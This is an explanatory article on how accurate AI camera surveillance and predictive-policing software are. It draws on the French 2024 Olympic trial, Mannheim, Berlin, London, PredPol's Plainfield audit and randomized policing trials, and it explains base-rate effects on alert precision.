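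The best case for reading faces comes from Cowen, Brooks and colleagues (2024), in *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*. They collected 45,231 recordings of people watching short videos and reporting how they felt. When the researchers averaged the expressions of everyone who had watched a video, they could predict the average feeling well, with a correlation of 0.70 in the United States and 0.80 in Japan. Predictions from one person's face, which is all a security camera captures, were only modestly accurate. The researchers had also told participants to use their faces expressively. Several of the researchers, including the lead author, worked at Hume AI, a company that develops emotion-reading software.

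*Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures* found that viewers in six countries matched the same expressions to 12 emotions, including anger and fear. That tells us how people interpret a face, which may differ from what the person feels. This agreement may also explain why reading faces seems easier than it is.

Criminals also have a reason to hide their intent. *A multi-level framework for the functions of emotions and their expressions* argues that whether an emotion comes with an expression depends on the advantages and disadvantages of showing it. Envy and regret seem to have no distinctive expression. A pickpocket gains nothing by looking like a thief, and may be calm anyway.

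### Spotting a fight before it starts

People can predict some crimes from video. Troscianko, Holmes and colleagues (2004), in *What happens next?*, showed 100 clips from British security cameras to 50 professionals and 50 untrained viewers. Eighteen clips stopped before a fight or vandalism, 18 showed similar scenes in which neither followed, and the rest were neutral. Viewers could distinguish the crime clips from both other kinds, and gestures and body position helped them most.

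Crundall and Eyre-Jackson, in *Predicting criminal incidents on the basis of non-verbal behaviour*, found that camera operators were right 69.5 percent of the time on the crime clips and their matches, and students 72 percent. This is real skill, because the matched clips ruled out simply picking the rougher-looking streets. That accuracy would still be too low for an alarm. If one scene in a thousand contained a crime, as in the Alexanderplatz example, viewers who were right 70 percent of the time, both on scenes with a crime and on scenes without one, would raise about 430 false alarms for each correct one. The real ratio should be better, because most street scenes are easier to dismiss than the matched clips.

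Other experiments gave weaker results. In a 2011 study by Grant and Williams, operators classified 55.5 percent of clips correctly and untrained viewers 46.5 percent, where chance was 50 percent. Crundall and Eyre-Jackson suspected that earlier tests had hidden the value of experience by freezing the last frame, which gave novices time to search it. They showed 20 clips to 30 police officers and 30 members of the public. For half of each group, the clips ended in a black screen instead of a frozen frame.

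Overall, participants recognised 73 percent of the crime clips and 65 percent of the harmless ones. The police seemed better at telling them apart when the screen went black, but the evidence was marginal (p = 0.078). There was clearer evidence that police were more inclined to predict a crime, whether or not one followed. Officers may learn from experience that missing an assault is worse than raising a false alarm, or they may just come to expect trouble.

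The crime clips ended just before the act. In one, a man had already pulled his arm back to throw a punch. Some of the harmless clips came from the same footage before the troublemakers arrived, so viewers did not always have to tell a dangerous man from a harmless one who behaved like him. They also watched one clip at a time, whereas 11 surveyed control rooms had between 27 and 520 cameras per operator.

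Waiting makes the judgement easier but leaves less time to act on it. Christina Howard, who led a comparison of camera operators and novices, said in the University of Bristol's *'Waiting strategy' helps street camera operators to judge suspicious events* that operators seem to take in more visual information to reduce ambiguity before deciding.

### Why stepping off a kerb is easier to predict

Drivers make similar predictions all the time. Crundall and Eyre-Jackson describe an experiment in which experienced drivers predicted better than novices what would happen next when a driving clip cut to black. When the last frame stayed on the screen, the novices did just as well, so much of the useful information was visible in a single picture if the viewer had time to find it.

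Developers of automatic braking also have to predict what pedestrians intend from how they move, but they have several advantages over developers of crime prediction. A person walking at 1.4 metres a second who is two metres from the road will reach it in under a second and a half unless she slows down, which a camera can see. She usually has no reason to hide what she is doing. Crossing a road is also much more common than committing a crime. If half the people at a kerb are about to cross, a system that classifies 70 percent of each group correctly will have a precision of 70 percent, far higher than the same system would have for crimes. The car can also brake at once, while a guard has to reach the scene.

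Someone may intend to commit a crime for hours without moving in any distinctive way. A person planning a burglary walks down the street like anyone else, and a neighbour may look through the same windows. A drawn-back fist, like a foot leaving the kerb, is different because the body has already begun the act. This fits Samad's test, in which predicted movement helped most half a second before a crime.

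### When the reason is outside the picture

Fights between groups might seem a promising middle case, because tension can build for minutes before anyone throws a punch. From 2015 to 2018, German social scientists and neuroinformatics researchers studied whether cameras and software could detect escalation in and around football stadiums. They used video, interviews and in-person observation.

They concluded that a system restricted to what is happening on the spot can predict escalation only to a limited extent. It also needs the judgement of people who know how these events usually unfold. Fans and police follow familiar routines on the way to a match, and the same behaviour can mean different things in different settings. A chanting crowd that surges towards a police line may be performing a weekly ritual or starting a fight. Current models can describe such a crowd much better than the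 software of 2018 could, but someone would still have to supply the information that the two sides fought last season.

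## How often are camera alerts right in real use?

Even if a camera could detect hostile intent far better than the people in these experiments, most of its alerts might be wrong because attackers are so rare. The share of wrong alerts can be calculated from the system's sensitivity, its false positive rate and the base rate of attackers.

### Working out the precision

Suppose N people cross a square and a share b of them are about to attack someone. There are N × b attackers, and a system with sensitivity s flags s × N × b of them. The other N × (1 − b) people are harmless, and a system with false positive rate f flags f × N × (1 − b) of those. Dividing the correct alerts by all alerts gives the precision, and N cancels out:

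precision = (s × b) / (s × b + f × (1 − b))

Now suppose 100,000 people cross the square in a day and 2 of them are about to attack. The software flags 90 percent of attackers and wrongly flags only 0.1 percent of everyone else, a tenth of the error rate in the Alexanderplatz example. On average it flags 1.8 attackers and 100 harmless people a day, so its precision is about 1.8 percent. If officers stopped everyone it flagged, they would stop about 56 innocent people for each attacker.

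Dividing correct alerts by false ones shows what would help most:

correct alerts / false alerts = (s / f) × (attackers / harmless people)

The first ratio, which describes the software, is 900 here, and that is very good. No developer can change the second, about 1 to 50,000, because it describes the square. Perfect sensitivity would raise the odds that an alert is right by only a ninth, but halving the false positive rate would double them. For half the alerts to be right, the software could wrongly flag only about two people in 100,000.

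The table shows what happens when an operator moves this software's threshold, assuming that the scores of attackers and harmless people follow bell curves of equal width.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Attackers flagged, of 2 | Harmless people flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 98% | 1.96 | 1,000 | 0.2% |
| As in the example | 90% | 1.8 | 100 | 1.8% |
| High | 74% | 1.5 | 10 | 13% |
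| Very high | 54% | 1.1 | 1 | 52% |

At the highest setting, about half the alerts are right, but the software misses nearly half the attackers. These figures assume a detector with an AUC of 99.9 percent, whereas research systems reach about 88 percent on the UCF-Crime benchmark.

A buyer also has to ask what unit the false positive rate applies to. The example gives each passer-by one score, but a real system scores overlapping windows of video all day. If 30 cameras each produced one score a second, that would be about 2.6 million scores a day, and an error rate of 0.1 percent per score would mean about 2,600 false alerts a day. Smoothing the scores reduces that number by an amount that depends on the product.

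Field trials mostly report precision, the share of alerts that are correct, because measuring it only requires checking the alerts. Sensitivity and the false positive rate are hard to measure in a public place, because someone also has to find out what happened when the software gave no alert.

### What France tested in 2024

The most detailed public figures come from the French trial of camera software around the Paris Olympics. The law that allowed the trial also created an evaluation committee, the Comité d'évaluation, which published its findings in *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025). Between April and December 2024, the Paris police, the national railway SNCF, the Paris transport operator RATP and the city of Cannes tried the software on about 800 cameras, at about 30 events and 70 sites. The whole trial cost about €0.9 million, according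 to the Senate's review, *Rapport d'information* (Dumont and de La Gontrie, 2025).

A decree listed eight things the software was allowed to report:

- a person or vehicle in a forbidden area
- movement in the wrong direction
- too many people in one place
- sudden crowd movements
- abandoned objects
- weapons
- fires
- people on the ground after a fall

The list did not include fights, although some RATP and SNCF staff asked for them to be added. The committee states that the software could analyse neither behaviour nor emotions. In the uses that worked best, an operator drew a shape on the camera's picture, for example around the tracks beyond a platform, and the software reported anyone inside it. That is easier than recognising a punch and much easier than predicting one, so good results here would be little evidence of how well software can forecast violence.

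The trial had handicaps too. The software did not learn from the footage it analysed in use, and the users had little time to adjust it. They set up many cameras in fine weather, then had to switch some off when heavy rain fell at the start of the Games. The software did worse at night and with cameras mounted high up or far away.

### Correct alerts that nobody needed

RATP and SNCF published the clearest counts. The figures below cover the Olympics, without the Paralympics.

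| User and event | Alerts | Correct | False | Precision | Operationally relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RATP, intrusion | 1,546 | 1,222 | 324 | 79% | 11 |
| RATP, crowd density | 346 | 305 | 41 | 88% | 1 |
| RATP, abandoned objects | 193 | 42 | 151 | 22% | 2 |
| SNCF, abandoned objects | 270 | 102 | 168 | 38% | 21 |

For intrusion and density, the software usually detected something that was really there. A precision of 79 percent is far higher than any in the worked example, mainly because people often enter forbidden areas, including many who work there. An alert about a maintenance worker walking along the track counted as correct, although no one needed it. One person could also set off several alerts, since RATP allowed a new one from the same camera after 30 seconds.

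Few intrusions are dangerous. Of RATP's 1,546 intrusion alerts, 79 percent correctly identified a person in a marked area, but only 11 alerts, or 0.7 percent, involved someone whom security staff needed to deal with.

Abandoned objects were harder to detect. Of SNCF's 168 false alerts, 94 came from station furniture and 35 from puddles, reflections and light. Of the 102 correct alerts, 81 were for cleaning equipment and similar items, which left 21 for objects worth checking. The software could not tell one person from another, so it could mistake a stranger walking past a forgotten suitcase for its owner. It could also miss an owner who was sitting down or whose clothes matched the floor. More seriously, it sometimes classed people, particularly homeless people, as objects when they were sitting or standing still.

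The two operators used "relevant" differently. RATP's count matches the 14 cases its alert team passed on to the security control room, while SNCF counted objects that were potentially dangerous or whose contents could not be seen. None of the 21 objects SNCF counted led staff to intervene. Its three interventions during the Olympics were all for intrusions.

SNCF also reported that more than 80 percent of its 989 Olympic alerts were correct, which is hard to reconcile with its other figures. It counted 660 correct intrusion alerts across all six of its events. Even if all 660 came during the Olympics, adding the 102 correct alerts for objects and 5 for dense crowds would give 767, or 78 percent of the 989. The gap is small, but it shows the risk of relying on operators' own totals. Each of the four users devised its own indicators.

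The Paris police compiled no statistics during the Olympics, saying officers were not yet used to the software. For the Paralympics, they reported 401 density alerts, 42 of them false, and 21 alerts for movement in the wrong direction, all correct. The committee observed that a single step the wrong way could trigger a wrong-direction alert.

These good results depended partly on high alert thresholds. Users often set the density threshold at more than five people per square metre so that ordinary crowds would not trigger alerts. RATP set the speed for a "crowd movement" so high that it got only one such alert, at a Taylor Swift concert before the Olympics, and none during the Games. With so few alerts, nobody can tell whether the software would detect a real stampede.

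### Did the alerts help?

According to the committee, extremely few interventions depended on the software. It counted one by the Paris police and seven by SNCF, including those before the Games. At Cannes, one alert led officers to check something on the spot.

RATP's results are harder to judge because its account differs from the committee's. RATP told the committee that it had made 62 operational interventions based directly on alerts. The committee reported that staff passed 62 cases to the control room for further checks, and that "a few" led to an intervention. The Paris police said that 55 of their Paralympic alerts had been useful and had prompted the command room to act, but the committee credited the software with only one intervention that would not have happened otherwise. The accounts may differ partly because checking a second camera can also count as acting on an alert.

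Some alerts clearly mattered. At the Gare du Nord, the software detected a person on the Eurostar tracks, who was willing to crawl under a locomotive. Police later arrested the person. SNCF said an accident there could have stopped trains to London for hours during the Games. RATP said it had halved its teams' response time after an alert.

The Olympics were also a poor test of whether the software helps, because Paris had so many police that officers usually saw trouble before an operator could tell them about it. At one stadium, a camera watched a side entrance that police were already guarding. The software was more useful at Vaires-sur-Marne, the rowing venue. It covered an uninhabited island there that had no permanent patrols, and cyclists could reach an intruder quickly. Even so, wind in the branches, animals and insects caused many false alerts.

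All four users wanted to continue. Five of six SNCF video operators said so in an internal survey, and one told the committee that the false alerts did not bother him because he could always see what had caused them. A Paris police officer was less impressed, saying "it may be the future, not the present". Dumont and de La Gontrie argue that interventions are too narrow a measure, because an alert can help an operator even if nothing turns out to be wrong. This argument is reasonable for a suitcase, which someone would otherwise have to find and check on foot, but it is weaker for the Cannes trial, where operators had to check an alert every half-minute.

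### An alarm every thirty seconds

Cannes first used the software at its film festival, from 14 to 26 May 2024. Seventeen cameras produced 37,194 alarms, or about 2,900 a day, which was too many for the one municipal officer on duty at a time to handle. Officers reviewed 25,639 of them, and none required anyone to go and look. Nobody reviewed the other 11,555, so it is unknown whether any of those needed a response.

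According to the committee, only the functions for detecting people in forbidden areas and wrong-way movement worked under festival conditions, and everyone the software found in a forbidden area was one of the venue's own security guards. The software mistook outstretched arms, and even someone scratching his nose, for a person with a gun. It also missed some guns that police officers wore close to the body. Adjusting the alert threshold could not have fixed both errors, because raising it to reduce false alarms can make the software miss more guns.

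Later tests at a music awards ceremony, a marathon and the Christmas market went better, after the city chose lower cameras, adjusted the settings with the supplier and raised the alert threshold. Officers received fewer false alerts and found the remaining ones more sensible. The software now detected the rifles of soldiers on patrol. It also reported a weapon at the market's funfair, which officers found was a blunt katana someone had won at a stall.

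That alert was correct in a sense, and sending someone was probably right. But the software still confused bag straps and pushchairs with guns, and at the marathon it had the direction of travel backwards, which the supplier didn't manage to fix before the race ended. The evidence of improvement comes mostly from what officers told the committee. Raising the threshold is bound to reduce the number of alerts, and no one measured how many more real events the software missed as a result.

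Fire detection and fall detection failed throughout. The software reported car headlights, illuminated signs and fountains at sunset as fires. Fall detection required it to distinguish people who had collapsed from people who had chosen to lie down, but it couldn't reliably distinguish either from other things in the street. In Cannes it classified the pavement as a person. The Paris police abandoned fall detection before the operational phase.

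Among the French results, fall detection matters most for behaviour software because it came closest of the eight functions to interpreting what a body is doing. Berlin wants its cameras to detect helpless people. On the night after the launch at Kottbusser Tor, Schwarzbeck watched a man get up from a mattress on the pavement, urinate into a bottle and lie down again. An operator might see at once that the man was living there, but the software would have to infer this from the image to avoid reporting him every time he lay down.

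### Eight years in Mannheim

Mannheim has been testing violence-detection software since 2018, far longer than the French trial lasted, but has published much less about the results. Kurz notes that neither the project's success nor its error rates are public. An evaluation is due in 2027.

Most of what is known comes from interviews. Markus Müller, the Fraunhofer researcher, told AlgorithmWatch (*In Mannheim, an automated system reports hugs to the police*) that officers at first switched the software off because it flagged so many movements. Later it was reporting hugs as strangling. The two look similar as stick figures because both show one person's arms around another's neck or shoulders.

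Müller did not think this was necessarily a problem. He said a stranger might hug someone from behind against her will, and a police officer should then take a look. Some assaults do begin that way, but if every hug is worth a look, alerts for hugs no longer count as false, and the system's measured precision rises even though the software hasn't changed. An evaluator would have to decide beforehand whether an alert for a hug is an error, or the officers who review the alerts will decide case by case.

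Schwarzbeck reports that the project now lists 15 kinds of behaviour. They include dancing, hugging and cycling as well as hitting, kicking, pushing and strangling, so that the software can learn to tell harmless movements from violent ones. This is a sensible response to the hugging problem, but without error rates we can't tell whether it has worked.

Real fights are too rare to supply enough training material, even in places the police regard as hotspots, so officers stage them. A salesman at a bicycle shop on one of the squares told AlgorithmWatch that in 2019 he saw plain-clothes officers get out of police vans and start fighting in front of the cameras. Officers now work from a script, according to Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Damit die KI lernt*. In the commentary *10.000 Filme für ein Hallelujah*, Kurz (2026) writes that the police have made 2,000 such films and want 10,000, and complains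 that there is still no evidence of any benefit.

Staged fights are safe to film, and the developers know when each blow lands. But officers acting out a punch hold back, and they probably don't stumble into bystanders or fight drunk in the rain, as people do outside a bar. Software that does well on additional staged fights has not necessarily become better at finding real ones. The French trial had the same problem with simpler tasks. A national laboratory had tested five competing products on footage the interior ministry made for the purpose, but the results in stations and streets differed from those in the laboratory.

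Supporters and critics disagree about Mannheim with little data to go on. The state's interior ministry presents the project as a European first. Schwarzbeck (2025), in *Hier wird die Überwachung getestet, die so viele Städte wollen*, visited the squares after seven years of testing and came away thinking that the technology works badly. Crime in the hotspots had already fallen between 2015 and 2017, before the software arrived, so a later fall could be a continuation of that trend and would not prove that the software works. Other cities have nevertheless adopted the idea.

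Hamburg tested the same system, and the evidence on its performance is largely anecdotal. Children kicking footballs set off alerts, but without a count of those alerts and of the useful ones, nobody outside the police can tell how common the false alerts were.

### The first weeks at Kottbusser Tor

Berlin's cameras have been running for too short a time to judge. Siebert reports that the 30 cameras hang at 15 locations and that the software monitors for certain crimes and emergencies around the clock. In August, Berlin's interior senator Iris Spranger said that the cameras detect dangers and would let the police deploy officers more precisely, according to n-tv's *Senatorin* (2026). Installation had only just begun, so she was describing the system's purpose.

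According to Schwarzbeck's *Harte Kritik an der KI-Überwachung* (2026), neighbours, researchers and politicians criticised the project just as early. Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, also criticised it in an interview with Kurz (2026), *Die Möglichkeit der anonymen Nutzung des öffentlichen Raums verschwindet* ("The possibility of using public space anonymously is disappearing"). That objection doesn't depend on the software's accuracy, because even a system that never made a mistake would film everyone. After the launch, Baack and Schwarzbeck asked a data protection specialist, a drug user, two social workers and two local traders for their views, which were mixed (*Verdrängung der Schwächsten*, 2026).

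The training data gives reason to doubt the accuracy of the alerts. Berlin's software learned partly from AI-generated videos, including one of two men fighting in a train, as Schwarzbeck (2026) reports in *Für die Überwachungs-KI gibt es nie genug Gewalt*. Generated video is cheap, and developers can produce as many fights as they need, in any light and from any angle. But the software then learns how a video generator depicts violence, which may differ from real violence in ways that no one notices until the cameras are in use. The developers also use recordings of passers-by, which should make the training material more realistic but intrudes on those people's privacy.

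Schwarzbeck watched a scene on the square that shows how little an outsider can find out. A man in a wheelchair was selling medicines from a rucksack. When a woman reached for them, another man shoved her shoulder, and she tried to push his arm away. No police came over, though a group of officers left the nearby station and drove off in a van. The cameras may not have covered the spot, or the light may have been too poor. The software may have detected the shove but scored it too low, or an officer may have checked an alert and rightly decided not to act. Someone with access to the system's records could probably narrow down the explanation in a few minutes.

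Such checks may be a long way off. Schwarzbeck writes that the trial phase in live operation will probably last until 2028. The three parties exploring a coalition in October agreed to evaluate the city's video surveillance in 2028, with the police taking part. They had not yet discussed what to do with the AI cameras, which the SPD helped to introduce and the Left wants removed.

### A London station and shop cameras

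Transport for London tested a wider range of functions at Willesden Green, an Underground station in north-west London, from October 2022 to September 2023. According to documents WIRED obtained, the software produced more than 44,000 alerts in that time, and staff received about 19,000 of them in real time. Its mistakes included flagging children as possible fare dodgers when they followed their parents through the ticket barriers. The developers lacked enough footage to train it to detect aggression, so they had it detect raised arms instead.

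Even if the software detected every raised arm in the station, that wouldn't show how well it detects aggression, because people also raise their arms to do things like point at a departure board. The total of 44,000 alerts doesn't show this either, because it combines easy tasks with hard ones. Willesden Green is therefore better evidence that a station can run such software than that the software can warn of violence.

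The French company Veesion sells software that analyses images from shop cameras for suspicious gestures, such as hiding goods. The Olympic trial did not cover the software, because the law behind the trial allowed algorithms to analyse video only for the security of large events. No independent test of the software's accuracy in working shops appears to be public.

A fair test would have to check whether customers paid. Someone who puts a bottle into her own bag makes the gesture the software looks for, but she has stolen nothing if she then pays. Suppose 1,000 people visit a shop in a day and 60 of them put goods into their own bags, of whom 10 steal and 50 pay. Software that detected every such gesture without error would report all 60, including the 50 who were innocent. To do better, it would have to distinguish how thieves put things into their bags from how other customers do. A shop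 could collect real figures by comparing a month of alerts with its till records and stock losses, as long as guards did not act on the alerts during that month.

### The events nobody counted

None of these deployments produced a reliable figure for missed events, so a low number of alerts can mean either that a place is quiet or that the software misses most of what happens there. The French committee asked several times for checks on samples of video, but the users did them only occasionally.

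The exceptions show how simple such a check can be. At Vaires-sur-Marne, the software had reported two police patrols in the forbidden area. When the committee asked, the police confirmed that no other patrols had gone there that day. SNCF compared its incident reports with the periods and cameras in the trial and found no missed event of the relevant kinds. However, it also found that the software could not have detected crowding at the Gare de Lyon on 30 July, because none of the cameras set up to measure density had been in a position to see it.

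The obvious way to find violence that the software missed is to watch video it did not flag, but this takes a great deal of time. Thirty cameras record 21,600 hours in a month. If the software missed 20 fights that month and each appeared on only one camera, a reviewer who picked hours at random would have to watch about 1,000 hours to find one.

Starting from known incidents would be much quicker. For every assault near Kottbusser Tor that police learned of through an emergency call, a patrol or a hospital, a reviewer could check whether a camera had a view of it and whether the software sent an alert. This would leave out assaults that no one reported, so it would estimate sensitivity only for the more visible cases. Evaluators could also stage incidents without telling the operators when, as the French committee wanted for abandoned objects, fires and intrusions.

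To test a forecast, the reviewer would also have to note when the alert came. An alert two seconds after the first punch would correctly detect the violence but fail to predict it. The French users did not need this distinction, because a person on the tracks is already somewhere they shouldn't be. None of the figures from France, Germany or London show how often a camera warned of an attack before it began.

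## What did audits and trials of predictive policing find?

Forecasts made without cameras are easier to check. A crime map or a list identifies places or people in advance, and police records later show at least some of what happened. Auditors have compared several of these forecasts with the records. A few researchers have also run trials in which officers used the forecasts on some days or in some districts but not others.

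### How PredPol's model works

PredPol's founders borrowed their model from the study of earthquakes. A large earthquake makes others nearby more likely for a while, and a burglary similarly makes further burglaries on its street more likely. Statisticians call such a process self-exciting.

Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing*, describe the version they tested. The software divides a police area into squares 150 metres wide and estimates a crime rate for each:

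rate = background rate + the sum, over past crimes in the square, of θ × ω × e^(−ω × days since the crime)

The background rate reflects how much crime the square had over the past year. θ is the average number of further crimes that each crime sets off, and ω sets how quickly the extra risk fades. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a square has a background rate of 0.01 crimes a day, θ is 0.2 and ω is 0.1. The day after a burglary, the rate is about 0.028, nearly three times the background. A month later it has fallen to 0.011.

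Nobody knows which burglaries were triggered by earlier ones, so the software starts by guessing the three quantities. It uses these guesses to estimate how likely each crime is to have followed from an earlier one, uses those probabilities to improve the guesses, and repeats both steps until the numbers barely change. In the trial, the software ran this calculation every morning and mapped the 20 highest-ranked squares for the coming shift.

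The map changed slowly. In one Los Angeles division, 97 percent of the squares were the same the next day and 62 percent were the same a month later. Most of the forecast therefore consisted of blocks with long-standing problems.

### Half a percent in Plainfield

PredPol, which renamed itself Geolitica in 2021, made 23,760 predictions for the police in Plainfield, New Jersey, between 25 February and 18 December 2018. Each gave a type of crime, a box about 500 feet (150 metres) wide and a police shift of just over 11 hours. *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes*, published by The Markup in 2023, compared the predictions with the town's crime reports. A prediction counted as correct if someone reported a crime of the predicted type in the box during the shift.

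The reporters removed 129 predictions for boxes that an officer had visited during the shift, because the visit might have prevented a crime. Of the remaining 23,631 predictions, fewer than 100 matched a crime, which is less than half a percent. Putting the visited boxes back made no real difference. Plainfield officials said they had never used the software to direct patrols and the visits were coincidences. That makes the town a good place to test whether the forecasts were accurate, but not whether acting on them prevents crime.

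The success rate of half a percent was low partly because each prediction covered only one city block during one shift. Plainfield had 336 reported crimes of the predicted types in that period, or about one a day, while the software made 80 predictions a day. Because the shifts overlapped, one crime could fulfil about two predictions. Even a perfect forecaster making 80 predictions a day would therefore have been right less than 3 percent of the time.

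Comparing the predictions with boxes placed at random is more informative. The Markup used boxes 600 feet wide to allow for imprecise addresses. Plainfield covers about six square miles, so about 465 of these boxes would cover the town. At a typical moment, the software had about 9 active boxes for robbery and aggravated assault and about 16 for burglary. On these assumptions, the last row of the table gives a rough estimate of how many crimes would have fallen in the same number of random boxes.

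| | Robbery and aggravated assault | Burglary |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions | 5,722 | 10,141 |
| Reported crimes | 139 | 116 |
| Crimes that matched a prediction | 20 (14%) | 8 (7%) |
| Expected matches with random boxes | about 3 (2%) | about 4 (3%) |

The Markup concluded that the software did "slightly better than blindly throwing darts at a map". That is a fair description of the burglary predictions, which had eight matches compared with four for random guessing, a difference that could be luck. For robbery and assault, the software did about seven times as well as random guessing.

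Doing better than darts is still a low standard, because officers already know which corners have robberies. Ana Lalley, the police chief of Elgin, Illinois, wrote in a 2019 thesis that many of her officers thought they could make similar predictions from experience. As with Dejaview's crime map, nobody has published a comparison of the predictions with a simple count of the previous year's crimes.

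The audit has other limits. It could count only crimes known to the police, and fewer than half of violent crimes in the United States are reported to them. Plainfield is a small town, and Geolitica had warned Elgin that the software might not work well in places with little crime.

### Where the boxes fell

In 2021, The Markup and Gizmodo examined which neighbourhoods the software picked, using predictions for 38 jurisdictions that reporters had found on an unprotected server. The predictions fell disproportionately in neighbourhoods with higher shares of low-income, Black and Latino residents than the jurisdiction as a whole.

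These predictions may not have changed what police did. In the 11 departments that supplied arrest data, arrest rates in the predicted areas were the same whether or not the software had predicted a crime that day. The pattern alone also doesn't show that the forecasts were wrong about these neighbourhoods. More crime may happen there. A federal survey also found that Black, Latino and poorer victims were more likely than others to report a crime, so a forecast built on reports would point to their streets more often even if the true crime rates were equal.

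Geolitica closed at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, the company formerly called ShotSpotter, hired Geolitica's engineers and took over its customers, but said it had not bought the code that made the predictions.

### Algorithm against analyst in Los Angeles

The best-known trial of whether acting on such forecasts reduces crime ran in three Los Angeles police divisions from November 2011 to January 2013. It covered burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles. Each day, a crime analyst and the algorithm separately chose 20 boxes on a map per shift, and a random draw decided which set officers received. The maps looked alike, so officers did not know whether the analyst or the algorithm had chosen the boxes. Commanders told them to "get in the box" whenever they had time. The three divisions had 124, 152 and 234 test days.

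Mohler and colleagues also measured accuracy on days when officers did not have the forecast being tested, so patrols could not distort the result. They ran the same check in two districts of Kent, England, where officers never received the boxes. The table shows the share of crimes that fell inside the boxes.

| | Algorithm | Analyst | Random boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southwest, Los Angeles | 4.7% | 2.1% | 1.0% |
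| Maidstone, Kent | 9.8% | 6.8% | 0.1% |
| Sevenoaks, Kent | 6.8% | 4.0% | 0.1% |

The algorithm clearly beat the analysts, but they weren't the strongest possible comparison. Their forecasts were statistically no better than a simple count of each block's crimes over the past week. The analyst in Southwest followed the latest incidents and moved nearly three-quarters of the boxes from one day to the next, while the algorithm hardly moved its own. Much of the algorithm's advantage may have come from keeping its boxes in the same places. If so, ranking blocks by last year's crime might have done almost as well, but the trial did not test such a ranking.

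The paper's best-known result, a 7.4 percent fall in crime, comes from comparing days when officers spent more time in the boxes with days when they spent less. The division had about one fewer crime for every 1,000 minutes officers spent in the algorithm's boxes. At average patrol levels, that comes to 4.3 fewer crimes a week, from a baseline of about 58 without such patrols. The estimate for the analysts' boxes was about half as large and not statistically significant.

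However, the trial did not randomize patrol time. Officers went to the boxes when they had no calls to answer, so they had more time for it on quiet days, when there was less crime anyway. This may explain some of the apparent effect. The trial also doesn't show that patrolling the algorithm's boxes prevented more crime than patrolling the analysts' boxes. The gap between the two estimates is only about three-quarters of its standard error, and it would have to be nearly four times as large for a trial of this size to detect it reliably.

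Because the choice of map was random, the paper's crime totals allow a simpler comparison. In the Foothill division there were 346 crimes on the 62 days when officers had the algorithm's map and 347 on the 62 days when they had the analyst's. In North Hollywood the daily averages were 8.7 and 8.9. In Southwest the totals were 981 and 936, although the second figure leaves out some shifts for which the analyst drew too few boxes. Crime was about the same whichever map the officers carried. Officers patrolled boxes on both kinds of day, so this comparison can't show whether the patrols themselves reduced crime.

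The researchers recorded how long officers stayed in each box but not what they did there, so the trial can't show whether the forecasts led to more searches or more friendly conversations. The seven researchers also had a stake in the result. Two had founded PredPol, three others held its stock, and the remaining two worked for the Los Angeles and Kent police.

### Shreveport and the problem of small trials

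The police in Shreveport, Louisiana, built their own model, and RAND, an American research organisation, published an evaluation of it in 2014. The model divided districts into squares 400 feet wide, estimated the chance that each would have a property crime in the coming month, and flagged those where the chance was 40 percent or more. A trial from June to December 2012 compared these forecasts with ordinary crime maps. Three districts sent overtime patrols to flagged squares, and three matched districts sent them to places where crimes had recently clustered.

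Compared with the same months a year earlier, each forecast district had about 40 fewer property crimes and each of the others about 24 fewer. The difference was far from statistically significant, but a trial with only six districts was unlikely to find a significant one. Its statistical power, the chance of detecting a real effect, was between 10 and 30 percent, while researchers usually aim for at least 80 percent. Crime would have had to fall by about 30 percent for the trial to detect it reliably.

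The police also did not carry out the plan as written. Commanders were supposed to meet every month to agree on what officers should do in the flagged squares, but the meetings never happened. Monthly patrol hours fell by more than 60 percent during the trial. In the two forecast districts that put in the most effort, crime fell by 35 percent relative to their matched districts in the first four months. The third district saw no such fall. Determined patrolling may have caused the drop, but RAND warned that normal variation in crime could also explain it.

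The flagged squares hardly changed from month to month. RAND's researchers watched officers open a new map and say they already knew where the hot spots were. Some officers thought the real benefit was having time to talk to residents, which a department could arrange without a forecast.

### What a marked car did in Philadelphia

Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment*, compared ways for police to respond to a forecast. A program called HunchLab picked three boxes, each 500 feet wide, in every district for an eight-hour shift. The researchers randomly divided 20 districts into four groups of five. In one group, officers heard about the boxes at roll call. Two other groups also assigned a car to the boxes, marked in one group and unmarked in the other. The last group policed as usual, without access to the program. The trial spent three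 months on property crime during the day, then three on violent crime in the evening.

The table shows the estimated difference in crime relative to the districts that carried on as usual. The estimates cover both the boxes and the blocks around them, because officers had to drive through those blocks to reach the boxes.

| | Property crime | Violent crime |
|---|---|---|
| Roll call only | 11% higher | 56% higher |
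| Marked car | 31% lower | 24% higher |
| Unmarked car | 13% higher | 4% higher |

None of these differences was statistically significant. For marked cars, the plausible effects on property crime range from a 73 percent fall to a 78 percent rise. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website, describes the rise in violent crime in the roll-call districts as statistically significant, but Ratcliffe and colleagues report that it was not. The percentages are large because the crime counts are small. In the five comparison districts, the forecast areas had 24 violent crimes in three months.

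HunchLab's forecasts were better than chance. In the comparison districts, the forecast areas covered about 7 percent of the land and had 14 percent of the property crimes. The trial's rules made the program less accurate. It had to select three boxes even in quiet districts, and the researchers let the program vary its selections slightly because officers in another city had found it boring to keep going back to the same block.

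The trial had no group that sent marked cars to places chosen from an ordinary crime map, so even a clear success for the marked cars would not have shown that forecasting helped. There is already good evidence for patrolling such places. Ratcliffe and colleagues cite a review in which noteworthy reductions in crime and disorder were reported for 80 percent of police efforts focused on hot spots. It is still unclear how much a forecast adds to a map of last year's crime.

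It may be very hard to find out whether patrolling the predicted boxes reduces crime. Taylor and Ratcliffe (2020), in *Was the pope to blame?*, calculated the trial's statistical power for the boxes alone. Property crime occurred in them on 3.3 percent of days in the comparison districts and 1.3 percent in the marked-car districts. The second figure is 60 percent lower, but the trial had only a 14 percent chance of detecting a difference that large. The title refers to a papal visit that interrupted the experiment. The interruption did not cause the low power, because doubling the length of the property-crime phase would have left it at about 14 percent. With 23 districts in each group instead of 5, it would have been about 32 percent.

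Making the patrolled areas 15 times larger would have raised the statistical power to 85 percent, because larger areas have more crime to prevent. But police buy these programs to learn which block to watch, and areas that large would put many more residents under extra patrols. A department may have to choose between a precise forecast and one it can test.

Overall, the trials don't show that forecasts reduce crime more than ordinary crime maps do, but the trials were too small to rule out a modest benefit.

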